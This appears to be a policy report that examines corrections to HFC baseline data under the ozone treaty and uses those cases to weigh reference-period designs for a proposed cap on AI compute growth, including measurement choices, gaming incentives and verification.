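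The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *List of Implementation Committee recommendations* shows that 17 countries asked to change their HFC baseline data in 2024 and 2025. The parties approved 13 of the requests, eight of them only after the countries supplied more evidence. The Cook Islands withdrew its request, and those from Armenia, Liberia and Somalia had not been approved by the end of 2025.

The list records each ruling separately and gives no total for CFC or HCFC baselines. Both HCFC requests in those two years succeeded, one from Guinea and one from Bosnia and Herzegovina. In an earlier case, the parties accepted the Philippines' evidence for new HCFC figures for 2009 and 2010, according to InforMEA's *Decision XXIX/17*.

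### Guinea's two errors

Guinea asked to raise its HFC figures for 2020 to 2022. In July 2025 the committee found the evidence insufficient. It also told Guinea to submit a correction to its HCFC figures for 2009 and 2010. Guinea had already agreed to that correction when it applied for money from the treaty's fund.

Guinea could not produce every invoice. A fire at its customs office had destroyed import permits, and importers blamed the pandemic for other missing papers. Guinea instead sent importers' reports listing the cylinders, the gas in each and its weight. The Secretariat found that the reports matched the new figures, and the parties approved both changes that autumn. The table's figures come from the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/9* and are in thousands of tonnes of CO2-equivalent.

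| Part of Guinea's baseline | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average HFC use, 2020–2022 | 1,343 | 1,780 |
| HCFC component | 484 | 19 |
| **Total** | 1,827 | 1,799 |

When Guinea corrected its data, the HFC component of its baseline rose by a third and the HCFC component fell by 96 per cent, so the total barely changed. If Guinea had corrected only its HFC figures, its baseline would be 26 per cent higher than it is now, and the error in its 2009 and 2010 HCFC figures would have raised its HFC limits indefinitely.

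### Requests with weaker evidence

Armenia has been asking since 2024 to raise its baseline by 56 per cent, or 266,218 tonnes of CO2-equivalent, which equals about 186 tonnes of HFC-134a a year. Armenia does not monitor trade within its customs union with Russia and other countries. Its representative estimated that 90 per cent of purchases went through two Russian online marketplaces. One reported delivering 7 tonnes between 2020 and 2025 but warned that its figure was incomplete. The other gave no figure.

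The request therefore rests mainly on a survey of HFC users. Committee members pointed out that a survey of equipment and stocks can give a very different result from the treaty's definition of consumption, which counts gas as it crosses the border. They also worried about setting a precedent for other members of customs unions. An independent check, paid for by the treaty's fund, should be ready in 2027.

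Mali asked to raise its baseline by 273.5 per cent after exceeding its limit. It consumed 1.77 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent in 2024 against a baseline of 0.40 million, and would still have been 19 per cent over the limit with the higher baseline. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2026) records that Mali extrapolated from a survey and supplied only signed declarations from importers as proof, so the committee asked for more evidence. Mali's explanation is plausible, since conflict has disrupted its record-keeping since 2012 and its import licensing did not fully work in the baseline years. But because it had already exceeded its limit, it also had a strong motive to find missing imports.

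Other countries have the same motive. EIA (2025) counted 14 developing countries that reported consumption above their baselines, 11 of them by at least 25 per cent. Both Morocco and Bosnia and Herzegovina appeared to have exceeded their 2024 limits until the parties raised their baselines.

Nigeria had the most at stake. Its correction roughly doubled its average HFC use for 2020–2022, from 9.5 million to 19.3 million tonnes, which allows it to use about 160 million more tonnes by the end of 2044. Without the correction, its 2024 consumption would have been nearly 60 per cent over the limit. The old figures also showed use rising more than sixfold between 2020 and 2022, which could easily have been mistaken for baseline inflation. The corrected figures show a rise of 85 per cent.

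### The American correction of 2023

In July 2023 the EPA lowered the US production baseline from 382,554,619 to 382,535,439 tonnes of CO2-equivalent. The change was 19,180 tonnes, or 0.005 per cent, equivalent to about 13 tonnes of HFC-134a. The correction reduced the annual production limit for 2024 to 2028 by 11,507 tonnes of CO2-equivalent.

The error came from gas that producers had sent to other sites to be destroyed or turned into other chemicals. Neither the treaty nor US law counts such gas as production, but the EPA had included it because it could not verify the amounts. According to the EPA's *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons* (2023), staff later checked which sites had received the gas, removed anything already counted elsewhere and subtracted the rest.

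The EPA found this error while correcting a much larger one. An importer had admitted over-reporting its imports for 2011 and 2012, despite certifying the reports as accurate under penalty of law. The agency checked the new figures against invoices and customs data and proposed cutting the consumption baseline by 3.6 million tonnes, or 1.2 per cent. Because the baseline averages three years, the company must have over-reported by about 10.9 million tonnes in total. If it filed the reports soon after those years, it could hardly have been trying to raise a baseline, because the Kigali Amendment and the US law came much later.

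Outsiders cannot repeat the EPA's calculation, because each company's production data are confidential.

### Do estimates invite inflated baselines?

Australia reported HFC data for 2011 to 2013 and then for 2019 because those were the years it had to report under the Kigali Amendment, which took effect in 2019. It had good HFC data from 2004. But CEEW researchers took the gap as a sign that Australia had estimated the earlier years, and this was part of the basis for their warning that estimates of past HFC use could inflate baselines.

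In their American example, most of the gap between the baseline and 2019 output has other explanations, and both later corrections lowered the figures. However, the production baseline rose from the 375 million tonnes proposed in 2021 to almost 383 million in the final rule later that year, after companies sent in new and revised data. This 2 per cent increase was far larger than the 2023 correction. The companies may have been reporting real output that the EPA had missed, but they also had an interest in a higher total.

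Developing countries' requests to revise their data seem at first to contradict CEEW. Ten of the eleven countries whose HFC data the parties revised in 2025 had reported too little, and only Brazil had reported too much. Brazil's 2022 figure had included licences that traders never used, and the correction cut its reported consumption for that year by 12 per cent.

This sample is biased, though, because a country that reported too much has little reason to ask for a lower limit. Côte d'Ivoire's baseline looks far too high for its 2024 use, but the country did not ask for a change between 2024 and July 2026. Belize, which had used the wrong unit conversions, did ask to cut its baseline by 67 per cent, and the committee backed the request in July 2026.

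The burden of proof can also discourage countries from making honest corrections that would lower their baselines. The Cook Islands reported that it had recorded HFC-134a as HFC-143a, which counts about three times as much toward the baseline. Correcting this would have lowered its baseline by 12 per cent, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat. The committee asked for more evidence, and the country withdrew its request.

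### What the checks can detect

| Check | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing one country's exports with another's imports | Shipments that one side did not report | Domestic output and unmonitored trade |
| Invoices and customs papers | The wrong gas, quantity or year | Imports that nobody documented |
| Site visits and equipment surveys | Use that the reports left out | When somebody bought the gas |
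| Atmospheric measurement | Large unreported emissions | Gas still in equipment or storage |

Trade records are the most useful check for countries that import all their HFCs. Exporters named the destination for 99 per cent of the exports they reported for 2024, and the Secretariat passed this information to 161 importing countries. Importers named the source for only 72 per cent of their imports. The Secretariat offered those figures to 71 exporting countries, and 25 confirmed that they wanted them.

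Customs papers can also show whether a shipment belongs in a baseline year. Bosnia and Herzegovina had recorded a 2022 import under 2023 because the shipment cleared customs late, and a packing list from China helped prove the actual import date.

A site visit gives less precise evidence of past consumption than records from the time. Turkmenistan asked to change its 1998 methyl bromide consumption from zero to 14.3 tonnes, weighted by ozone-depleting potential. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIX/24*, from 2007, praises the country's inspections of sites that used the chemical. Nine years later, an inspection could show that the original figure of zero was probably wrong, but it could not establish the new figure without such records.

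Atmospheric measurements have revealed a large gap in countries' reports of HFC-23 emissions. In 2024 the treaty's scientific panel estimated that 75 to 89 per cent of world emissions were missing from these reports, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 27 October* (2024). The panel attributed about 20 to 50 per cent of the gap to China. The United States and Canada wanted the countries concerned to investigate, but China objected to being singled out, and the final decision only encouraged further study.

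HFC-23 suits this method because HCFC-22 factories release it directly, whereas most other HFCs stay in equipment for years. The treaty's fund has set aside $9.25 million for three pilot monitoring projects. These could improve regional estimates but are unlikely to settle a case like Armenia's.

None of these checks can tell whether a customer needed the gas or a firm made it to raise a baseline.

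### Accuracy against influence

Setting baseline years in the future gives firms time to expand, but it should at least give governments time to prepare good records. The HFC cases suggest that governments often failed to use that time. Group 1 countries learned their baseline years in 2016, yet Morocco's customs system could not identify individual blends until 2023, after the baseline period had ended. Correcting the data raised Morocco's baseline by 42 per cent. The known error in the American consumption baseline was only 1.2 per cent, even though Congress chose baseline years that had ended seven years earlier.

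The difference is that American companies were already reporting their HFC production and trade in 2011. Having good records seems to matter more than whether the baseline years are past or future, and whether such records exist would also be a question for AI computing.

A country that under-reported its imports can correct the figure years later if the invoices still exist. The correction procedure does not cover production that was real but unnecessary, such as the gas that Chinese firms made to win quotas, because the reported figure is accurate.

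Group 2 had more than seven years to prepare, but its data may have gaps too. At the end of October 2025, 22 months into the baseline period, Oman, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia had not notified the Secretariat of a working licensing system for HFC imports and exports. They may have had one without reporting it, as Angola did. If they had no such system, part of their baselines will depend on estimates.

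## Choosing a reference period for an AI compute growth cap

A compute growth cap would limit how fast the computing behind AI may grow, starting from the amount a company or country used in a reference period. No country has adopted one. Leicht complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (November 2026) that "no one knows" what slowing AI to a chosen pace would mean or how it would work. Several proposals exist, and they treat the starting level in very different ways.

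Engineers measure computing in floating-point operations, each a single arithmetic calculation on a chip. A developer uses computing first to train a model and then for inference, which means running the model for customers.

### What the proposals say about a starting level

The clearest growth cap appeared on an online forum in 2023. It would limit the growth of training runs to 0.2 orders of magnitude a year until 2050. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the permitted growth is 10^0.2, or about 58 per cent a year. For a single model, the limit in year Y is

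10^(24 + 0.2 × (Y − 2022)) operations

The limit starts at 10^24 operations in 2022 for everyone. Nobody can raise it by computing more, because it doesn't depend on past use. Under the formula, it rises to about 6 × 10^24 operations in 2026 and reaches 10^26 in 2032. But GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, already exceeded the limit. One critic pointed out that developers without such a model would have had to wait until 2029 to train one, and doubted that they would agree to this.

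*AI Cap-and-Trade* leaves training alone and would give companies tradable allowances for inference. Its grandfathering option would set each allowance at a fraction of the company's past use, but it names no baseline years. The paper prefers a different formula:

allowance = current output × benchmark × assistance factor

Output is the number of operations the company performs, the benchmark is the power an efficient company needs per operation, and the assistance factor is normally 1. In effect, the reference period never ends. The paper cites the European carbon market's two-year rolling average as an example of how to measure output.

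The paper proves that a company would use fewer operations under this system, but the proof treats the allowance as a fixed number. Suppose an operation costs a, a permit for one operation sells for b, and k sets how quickly the benefit of more computing declines. The company then chooses (k / (a + b))^(1/(k+1)) operations. The formula adds b to a because each operation uses up a permit that the company could have sold.

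If the allowance follows output, as the paper's formula requires, a company exactly as efficient as the benchmark uses permission worth b for each extra operation but also earns permission worth b. The two cancel, so the company chooses (k / a)^(1/(k+1)), the same as with no system. A rolling average would delay the extra allowance and restore a little of the system's effect. Sterner and Muller found the same kind of output subsidy in emissions trading.

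*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, an article by Christoph for the World Economic Forum, suggests capping the total computing available for high-stakes training runs "within a given period". Developers would buy permits, and those with better safeguards would need fewer. If the regulator auctions the permits, no company needs its own baseline, but somebody still has to choose the first total. The article leaves that total open, though Christoph notes that the European Union set its first carbon cap too high, which made permits plentiful and crashed their price.

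Most of the proposals from late 2026 do not use a historical reference period. In August, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggested that American developers devote minimum shares of their computing to certain uses, for example 70 per cent to outside customers and 25 per cent to safety work whose results they would publish. In November, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposed a 15 per cent cap on the share of computing that goes to making AI more capable.

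A cap on the share of computing used for research needs no reference period, but it doesn't limit growth for long. Larsen and Dean's example company uses 64 per cent of its computing for such research. Cutting that to 15 per cent reduces research computing by a factor of 4.3. If the company's total computing grows 3.3-fold a year, research computing returns to its old level in about 15 months. The company can also gain research computing by buying chips for its customers, which raises the total.

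Other recent proposals would limit something other than computing. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, includes "speed limits" on AI building better AI among five principles for legislation. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) thought this would help, but less than other measures, partly because developers could game it.

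| Proposal | What it limits | Starting level |
|---|---|---|
| Forum target, 2023 | Operations in one training run | 10^24 in 2022, for everyone |
| *AI Cap-and-Trade* | Power for inference | Current output (years left open under grandfathering) |
| Christoph | Total computing for high-stakes training | Open |
| Lifland and colleagues | Shares of a company's computing | None needed |
| Larsen and Dean | Share spent on making AI more capable | None needed |
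| Amodei's speed limits | How soon a new model may help build the next | None needed |
| Pachocki | Pretraining loss and other measures | Levels still to be agreed |

None of them combines a growth cap with a reference period for each company or country, as a cap modelled on the ozone treaty would. The forum target comes closest, but it gives everybody the same limit.

### What a cap could count

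The choice of measure matters more for computing than for refrigerants, because the candidate measures are growing at very different speeds. Most of the current estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group. Luke Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates the world's total AI chip capacity. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* tracks manufacturers' quarterly sales, and *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, also by Josh You, tracks what two large developers pay. The only figure here for training runs is older. It comes from Stanford's 2025 AI Index, as reported in Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026).

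| Measure | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|
| Computing used to train notable models | 5.3-fold | 28-fold |
| Anthropic's spending on computing | 4-fold | 16-fold |
| World capacity of AI chips | 3.3-fold | 11-fold |
| OpenAI's spending on computing | 3-fold | 9-fold |
| Capacity of AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5-fold | 6-fold |
| Electricity for all data centres, forecast to 2030 | 1.15-fold | 1.3-fold |

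The forum target counts **operations in the largest training run**, which is the hardest of the four for an outsider to check. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Developers usually keep these figures secret for competitive reasons, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

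The disclosure led at least one outside estimator to redo a guess for the Claude Opus 4 models, cutting it from about 50,000 chips' worth of computing to about 25,000, in a discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Under a cap of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, a baseline set at double the true figure would permit an extra year and a half's worth of growth.

Even an honest company would need further rules to report the number. Chips can do arithmetic with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. Older chips do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, and the same estimator puts the ratio for Nvidia's new Rubin chips at 4.4. A company using Rubin chips could therefore more than quadruple its count in a reference year by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers. Developers also keep training old models, so the rules must define when one training run ends and another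 begins.

A cap could apply to total computing used. Cloud companies already log and bill by the chip-hour, as Christoph points out, and splitting one big run into several small ones doesn't change the total. But the total includes inference, so capping it would restrict customers as well as research.

Chip-hours also need weights, as gases do under the ozone treaty. A regulator might convert every chip into Nvidia H100 equivalents. But Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which raw capacity grew only 2.6-fold. A weight based on raw speed would have counted only the 2.6-fold increase. Weights for gases are more stable, since a tonne of HFC-134a warms the climate as much in 2026 as it did in 2016.

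If the baseline counts chips owned, sales are comparatively easy to follow because few companies design AI chips. But ownership is a poor guide to how much the chips are used, and deliveries are uneven. Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Josh You in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. For a buyer of those chips, choosing the third quarter instead of the second as the reference period could make a very large difference to its baseline.

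Data-centre power is metered at the site, and inspectors can see a large data centre from the outside. Power is also the slowest-growing of the measures considered. Christoph cites an International Energy Agency forecast that data centres will use 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 415 in 2024. With growth that slow, the choice of baseline year would matter much less. But the forecast includes data centres that do no AI work, and a limit on power leaves companies free to install better chips. In the AI Index's figures, training compute grew 5.3-fold a year while the power used for it only doubled.

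Total computing used looks like the best baseline of the four because it is hard to split up and the bills for past use should still exist.

### Records, rented chips and uneven schedules

A past reference period is only as reliable as the records from that time. When the Montreal Protocol was extended to HFCs, countries with long-standing reporting did well, but many others had to reconstruct their import figures afterwards. AI companies are probably somewhere between these two groups, because they must know how many chip-hours they paid for but may never have sorted them by purpose.

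Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company divides its computing, which outside evaluators are to check. Dean and Larsen (2026) describe a fuller system in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, on their proposal's website. A company would log every job with its user, chip type and hours, estimate how many chips stood idle, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an auditor to check. Dean and Larsen think extra safeguards could keep the error to about 6 per cent, even if the company tried to cheat. Under a cap of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, a 6 per cent error in the baseline equals about six and a half weeks of growth.

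*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland 2026) argues that nearly every limit on the inputs to AI research depends on such disclosures, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. But during a future reference period, a company would want every chip counted, including idle ones, and would start hiding them only when the limit began.

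Rented chips could count toward the baseline of either their owner or their user. AI developers rent on an enormous scale. In a September newsletter in *AI*, Parekh (2026) puts Anthropic's computing commitments at $517 billion and OpenAI's at $750 billion. If the rule counts chips owned, much of the baseline goes to the chips' owners, who could then rent to other customers. If it counts chips used, the developer keeps the allowance after the lease ends. Either rule can work, but every country has to use the same one. If one country counted owners and another counted users, some chips would appear in two baselines and others in none.

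Using different reference periods for different countries would create another loophole. A cloud company could rent a cluster to users in one country during that country's reference year, then to users in a second country during its reference year two years later, and the same chips would raise both baselines. A cylinder of HFC gas can't raise two baselines this way, because the customer who buys it uses it up.

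Training schedules can distort a baseline even when no company is trying to influence it. According to a December post by Parekh (2026) in *AI*, Anthropic postponed the start of its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. The outside estimator mentioned above guesses that this run will take about 1.5 × 10^27 operations, five times as many as the company's Fable 5.0 model. If a cap based each company's baseline on the largest run it started in 2026, this voluntary delay would have cut Anthropic's baseline by about four fifths.

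A rule based on total computing would reduce this effect, since the same chips would have been used for other work in November and December. Counting a run's operations in the months when they took place would also help. The ozone treaty averaged across uneven years, but averaging works less well when the quantity is growing this fast.

### Why fast growth changes the arithmetic

The figures below are this report's own calculations. They assume that a company's computing grows fourfold a year. Epoch estimates that rate for Anthropic's spending and a slower one for the world's chips.

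If AI compute grows fourfold a year, moving the reference year two years later raises the baseline 16-fold. For a country whose HFC use grew by 10 per cent a year, the same move would have raised the baseline by 21 per cent. Under a cap that allows growth of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, a 16-fold increase equals about six years of permitted growth. If the cap's own growth also starts two years later, the net increase is still 6.4-fold, or about four years of permitted growth.

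A past reference year can be surprisingly harsh. Suppose governments choose 2024 and bring the cap into force in 2027, with growth permitted from 2024 onwards. The company's limit for 2027 is then about four times its 2024 level, but without the cap it would have used 64 times its 2024 level. It would have to cut its planned compute use for 2027 by 94 per cent.

Using the latest complete year avoids most, but not all, of this problem. If a company's compute use grows smoothly fourfold over the year, its use at the end of December is about 1.85 times its average for the year. A limit 58 per cent above that average is still about 14 per cent below the end-of-December rate, so a cap that nominally permits generous growth would begin with a cut. The CFC negotiators did not have this problem, because CFC output grew much more slowly.

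Averaging the baseline over several years weakened the incentive to inflate HFC use, but it would do less for AI compute. For a company that uses 1, 4 and 16 units in three successive years, the table shows how much its baseline would rise if it doubled its use in just one of those years.

| How the baseline is calculated | First year doubled | Middle year doubled | Last year doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
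| Ordinary average, flat use (for comparison) | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Ordinary average, fourfold growth | 5% | 19% | 76% |
| Geometric mean, fourfold growth | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| Median, fourfold growth | 0% | 100% | 0% |

With an ordinary average, the last year largely determines the baseline. Doubling the last year's figure raises the baseline from 7 units to 12.3. A three-year average is then not much better than a single year, and firms have had the longest notice of the year that counts most.

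A geometric mean multiplies the three figures and takes the cube root, which limits the rise from doubling any one year to 26 per cent. However, doubling the first year's figure takes one extra unit while doubling the last year's takes sixteen, and both raise the baseline equally, so a company that knew the rule in advance would concentrate on inflating the first year. The geometric mean is also zero for any company that used no computing in one of the years, which would shut out new companies. The median ignores the first and last years in this example, but it would give companies a reason to inflate the middle year.

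The bigger difference from the ozone treaty is what happens after the baseline is set. Under a growth cap of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year,

limit in year t = B × 10^(0.2 × t)

where t is the number of years since the reference period. Doubling B puts a company about 1.5 years ahead (log10 2 divided by 0.2), and it stays 1.5 years ahead for as long as the cap lasts. In a phase-down the extra tonnes shrink with every step. Here they grow by 58 per cent a year.

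One extra unit in a three-year reference period adds a third of a unit to B. If the limit binds throughout, that extra unit permits about 89 more units over the first ten years. The corresponding figure for a Group 1 country's HFCs was 5.5 over 21 years. Discounted at 10 per cent a year, the 89 units still come to about 41, because the allowance grows much faster than 10 per cent a year. These figures overstate the financial gain, since a unit of computing will probably be worth much less in ten years. Even so, firms would have far more to gain from a future reference period than the HFC producers did.

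### A past reference period

Industrialised countries accepted past baseline years for every substance in the ozone treaty, starting with 1986 for CFCs. The equivalent for computing would be the last complete year or quarter before governments announced that they were considering a cap. A quarter would be more up to date, since compute use that quadruples each year grows by 41 per cent each quarter, but a late chip delivery or a postponed training run would distort it more.

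Nobody could add to such a baseline after the announcement, but firms might have guessed beforehand that a limit was coming. More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter in July 2026 calling for tools to pace AI development, so a company could reasonably expect a possible limit to be based on recent use. Some American HFC importers seem to have acted on that kind of expectation in 2021. It would be almost impossible to tell whether AI companies had done the same, because they were buying every chip they could get anyway.

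The main objection would come from countries that have few chips. About 72 per cent of the world's AI computing since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. If both countries' limits grew at 58 per cent a year from that starting point, the ratio would stay at about seven to one, and the absolute gap would be about a hundred times as wide after ten years. Delegates objected in 1986 that a freeze would protect the existing CFC producers. That protection ended when the limits reached zero, but a growth cap has no end point.

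China and India refused early baselines for HFCs, when the stakes were smaller. China seems unlikely to accept one for computing, at least without something in return.

### A past period with terms for unfinished sites

A large data centre takes years to plan and build, so a cap based on a past reference period would leave some half-finished. Article 2(6) of the Montreal Protocol made a small exception for unfinished plants.

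Companies would probably rush to sign contracts. Hutcheson, in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, concludes from Anthropic's expansion that money is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more computing, so companies could sign quickly. Anthropic already has commitments of $517 billion, equal to almost 13 years of spending on computing and infrastructure at its rate in the third quarter of 2026, about $40 billion a year. If the exception covered every signed contract, it would be much larger than the baseline.

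The terms would therefore have to depend on something that takes longer than signing a contract. A site might qualify only if it had a grid connection and had poured its foundations before the talks became public. It would also need a completion date and a limit on the computing it could add. The rule should specify the period in which the site's use counts, which Article 2(6) did not do.

A ceiling in megawatts would be easy to check but would let the owner fill the building with better chips later. A ceiling in chips or operations is tighter, but chips tend to arrive late in construction, so the owner may not know which model it will install.

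Newcomers would object that this exception mostly helps companies that were already ahead. A site that a government in Africa or South Asia was still planning would not count, while a half-built American site of the same size would count in full. Moving the qualifying date later would admit more newcomers, but it would also admit more contracts that companies had signed just to qualify.

### A past period plus a fixed addition

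The third option adds an amount that nobody can influence. The closest precedent is the HCFC component of HFC baselines.

The addition could turn out to be too large, as the HCFC component did in many countries. If the cap rose by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, a company whose compute grew fourfold a year would use up the excess from a baseline three times too high in about 14 months. But in countries where compute grew more slowly than the cap, the unused allowance would get bigger every year.

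An equal addition for every country would help newcomers most. Suppose the leading country used 100 units in the reference year and a newcomer used 1. Adding 5 to each gives limits of 105 and 6. The addition equals about five and a half weeks of permitted growth for the leader and almost four years for the newcomer. But if all 198 parties to the ozone treaty received 5 units, the additions would total 990 units, nearly ten times what the leader used. Most of those countries could not use their share soon, and if they could sell it, the world's total use would jump.

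Population would be a better basis because it is hard to inflate. The Soviet Union's 1986 plan for CFCs divided the whole limit by population. Adding a small allowance per person would be less drastic, although the United States would probably object that most of it would go to China and India.

If each company received a fixed addition, a developer could set up ten subsidiaries and claim it ten times. Christoph warns that developers could similarly split up their workloads to stay below a threshold. Giving the addition to countries and letting each one divide it among its companies would avoid this problem at the international level, but governments would then face it at home.

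### A future reference period

Chinese producers who expanded during the HFC baseline years to win quotas probably sold some HFC-32 at a loss. AI companies might not have to take losses to raise their baselines. Sevilla finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. An extra chip would probably earn money immediately, and it would also raise the company's baseline.

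The supply of chips would limit how much compute companies could add to raise their baselines. If factories are running at full capacity, companies can only outbid one another. Chips would become more expensive and go to whichever company valued a higher baseline most, while total compute worldwide would rise less than one might expect from each company's spending. A longer notice period would weaken this limit because manufacturers could build new factories.

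A company could inflate its baseline most cheaply by using chips it already has. In Larsen and Dean's example company, 7 per cent of the computing capacity is idle, and running all of it on worthless jobs would raise the count by about 7.5 per cent. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic could raise the count much more if the baseline measured raw operations. An auditor might spot worthless jobs in a detailed log, but a company could easily find research of little use to run instead.

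Low prices and a later drop in output revealed the contest over HFC baselines, but those signs would not be much help in detecting a similar contest over AI compute. Because customers are waiting for more computing, such a contest might cause neither.

Late entrants would prefer a future period to the other three designs because it gives them time to catch up. How much it helps them depends on who can grow fastest, which may well be the companies that already have money and suppliers. Long notice would also make the cap meaningless. Group 1 had three years and two months' notice of its HFC baseline, and Group 2 had seven years and two months. If world chip capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year, it would be 44 times larger after the first interval and more than 5,000 times larger after the second. Growth is unlikely to continue at that rate for so long, but even half that growth would make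 any cap based on the later level too high to be effective.

A mixed design, such as a future period with a ceiling at some multiple of past use, could reduce the problem. Three European countries proposed this for HCFCs in 2007. But at current growth rates, the leading AI companies would reach almost any reasonable ceiling early, so the ceiling would become their baseline.

### Where the comparison with ozone fails

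Better algorithms can make an AI system more capable without more computing, and Kaplan attributes much of the recent progress to them. The estimator in backslashN's discussion guesses that methods that became available in 2026 make each operation worth about three operations under older methods. If growth is capped at 0.2 orders of magnitude per year, one such improvement equals 2.4 years of permitted growth, and no baseline would reflect it.

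Later stages of training can have a similar effect. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. A regulator could lower the permitted growth rate whenever algorithms improved, perhaps by tracking a basket of tests as statisticians track prices. But that would use compute limits to cap capability, and the reference period would matter less than the choice of tests.

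Chips also last longer than refrigerants in use. An importer who bought too much refrigerant gas in a baseline year had to store it or sell it cheaply, and customers then used it up. A company that buys too many chips still has them when the limit starts, and can sell them, rent them out or keep them switched off for later. If world capacity went on growing 3.3-fold a year while permitted use grew by 58 per cent, capacity after five years would be 39 times what the cap allowed. Manufacturers would surely stop building long before that, but any large stock of idle chips would make it easy for a company or government to break the cap suddenly. CFC plants posed the same risk on a much smaller scale.

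People disagree about how useful a precedent ozone is. In an online discussion that Dlal started, one participant called it an exceptionally easy problem, with few factories and ready substitutes. Another replied that AI is also concentrated, in a handful of companies. That concentration would make computing easier to count. But CFC producers could accept a shrinking limit because they had other chemicals to sell, and the closest substitute for computing is a better algorithm, which would defeat the purpose of the cap.

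Finally, governments set the Montreal Protocol's baselines in a treaty they wanted to conclude. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that President Trump rejected a slowdown in September 2026 on the grounds that America had to stay ahead of China. The executive who had proposed the slowdown conceded that a limit both countries could verify might not be achievable. The United States could still adopt a cap alone. A domestic regulator would then divide the limit among companies, as the EPA did with HFCs, without needing China to accept a reference year, but it would have to persuade American companies that Chinese companies would not overtake them in the meantime.
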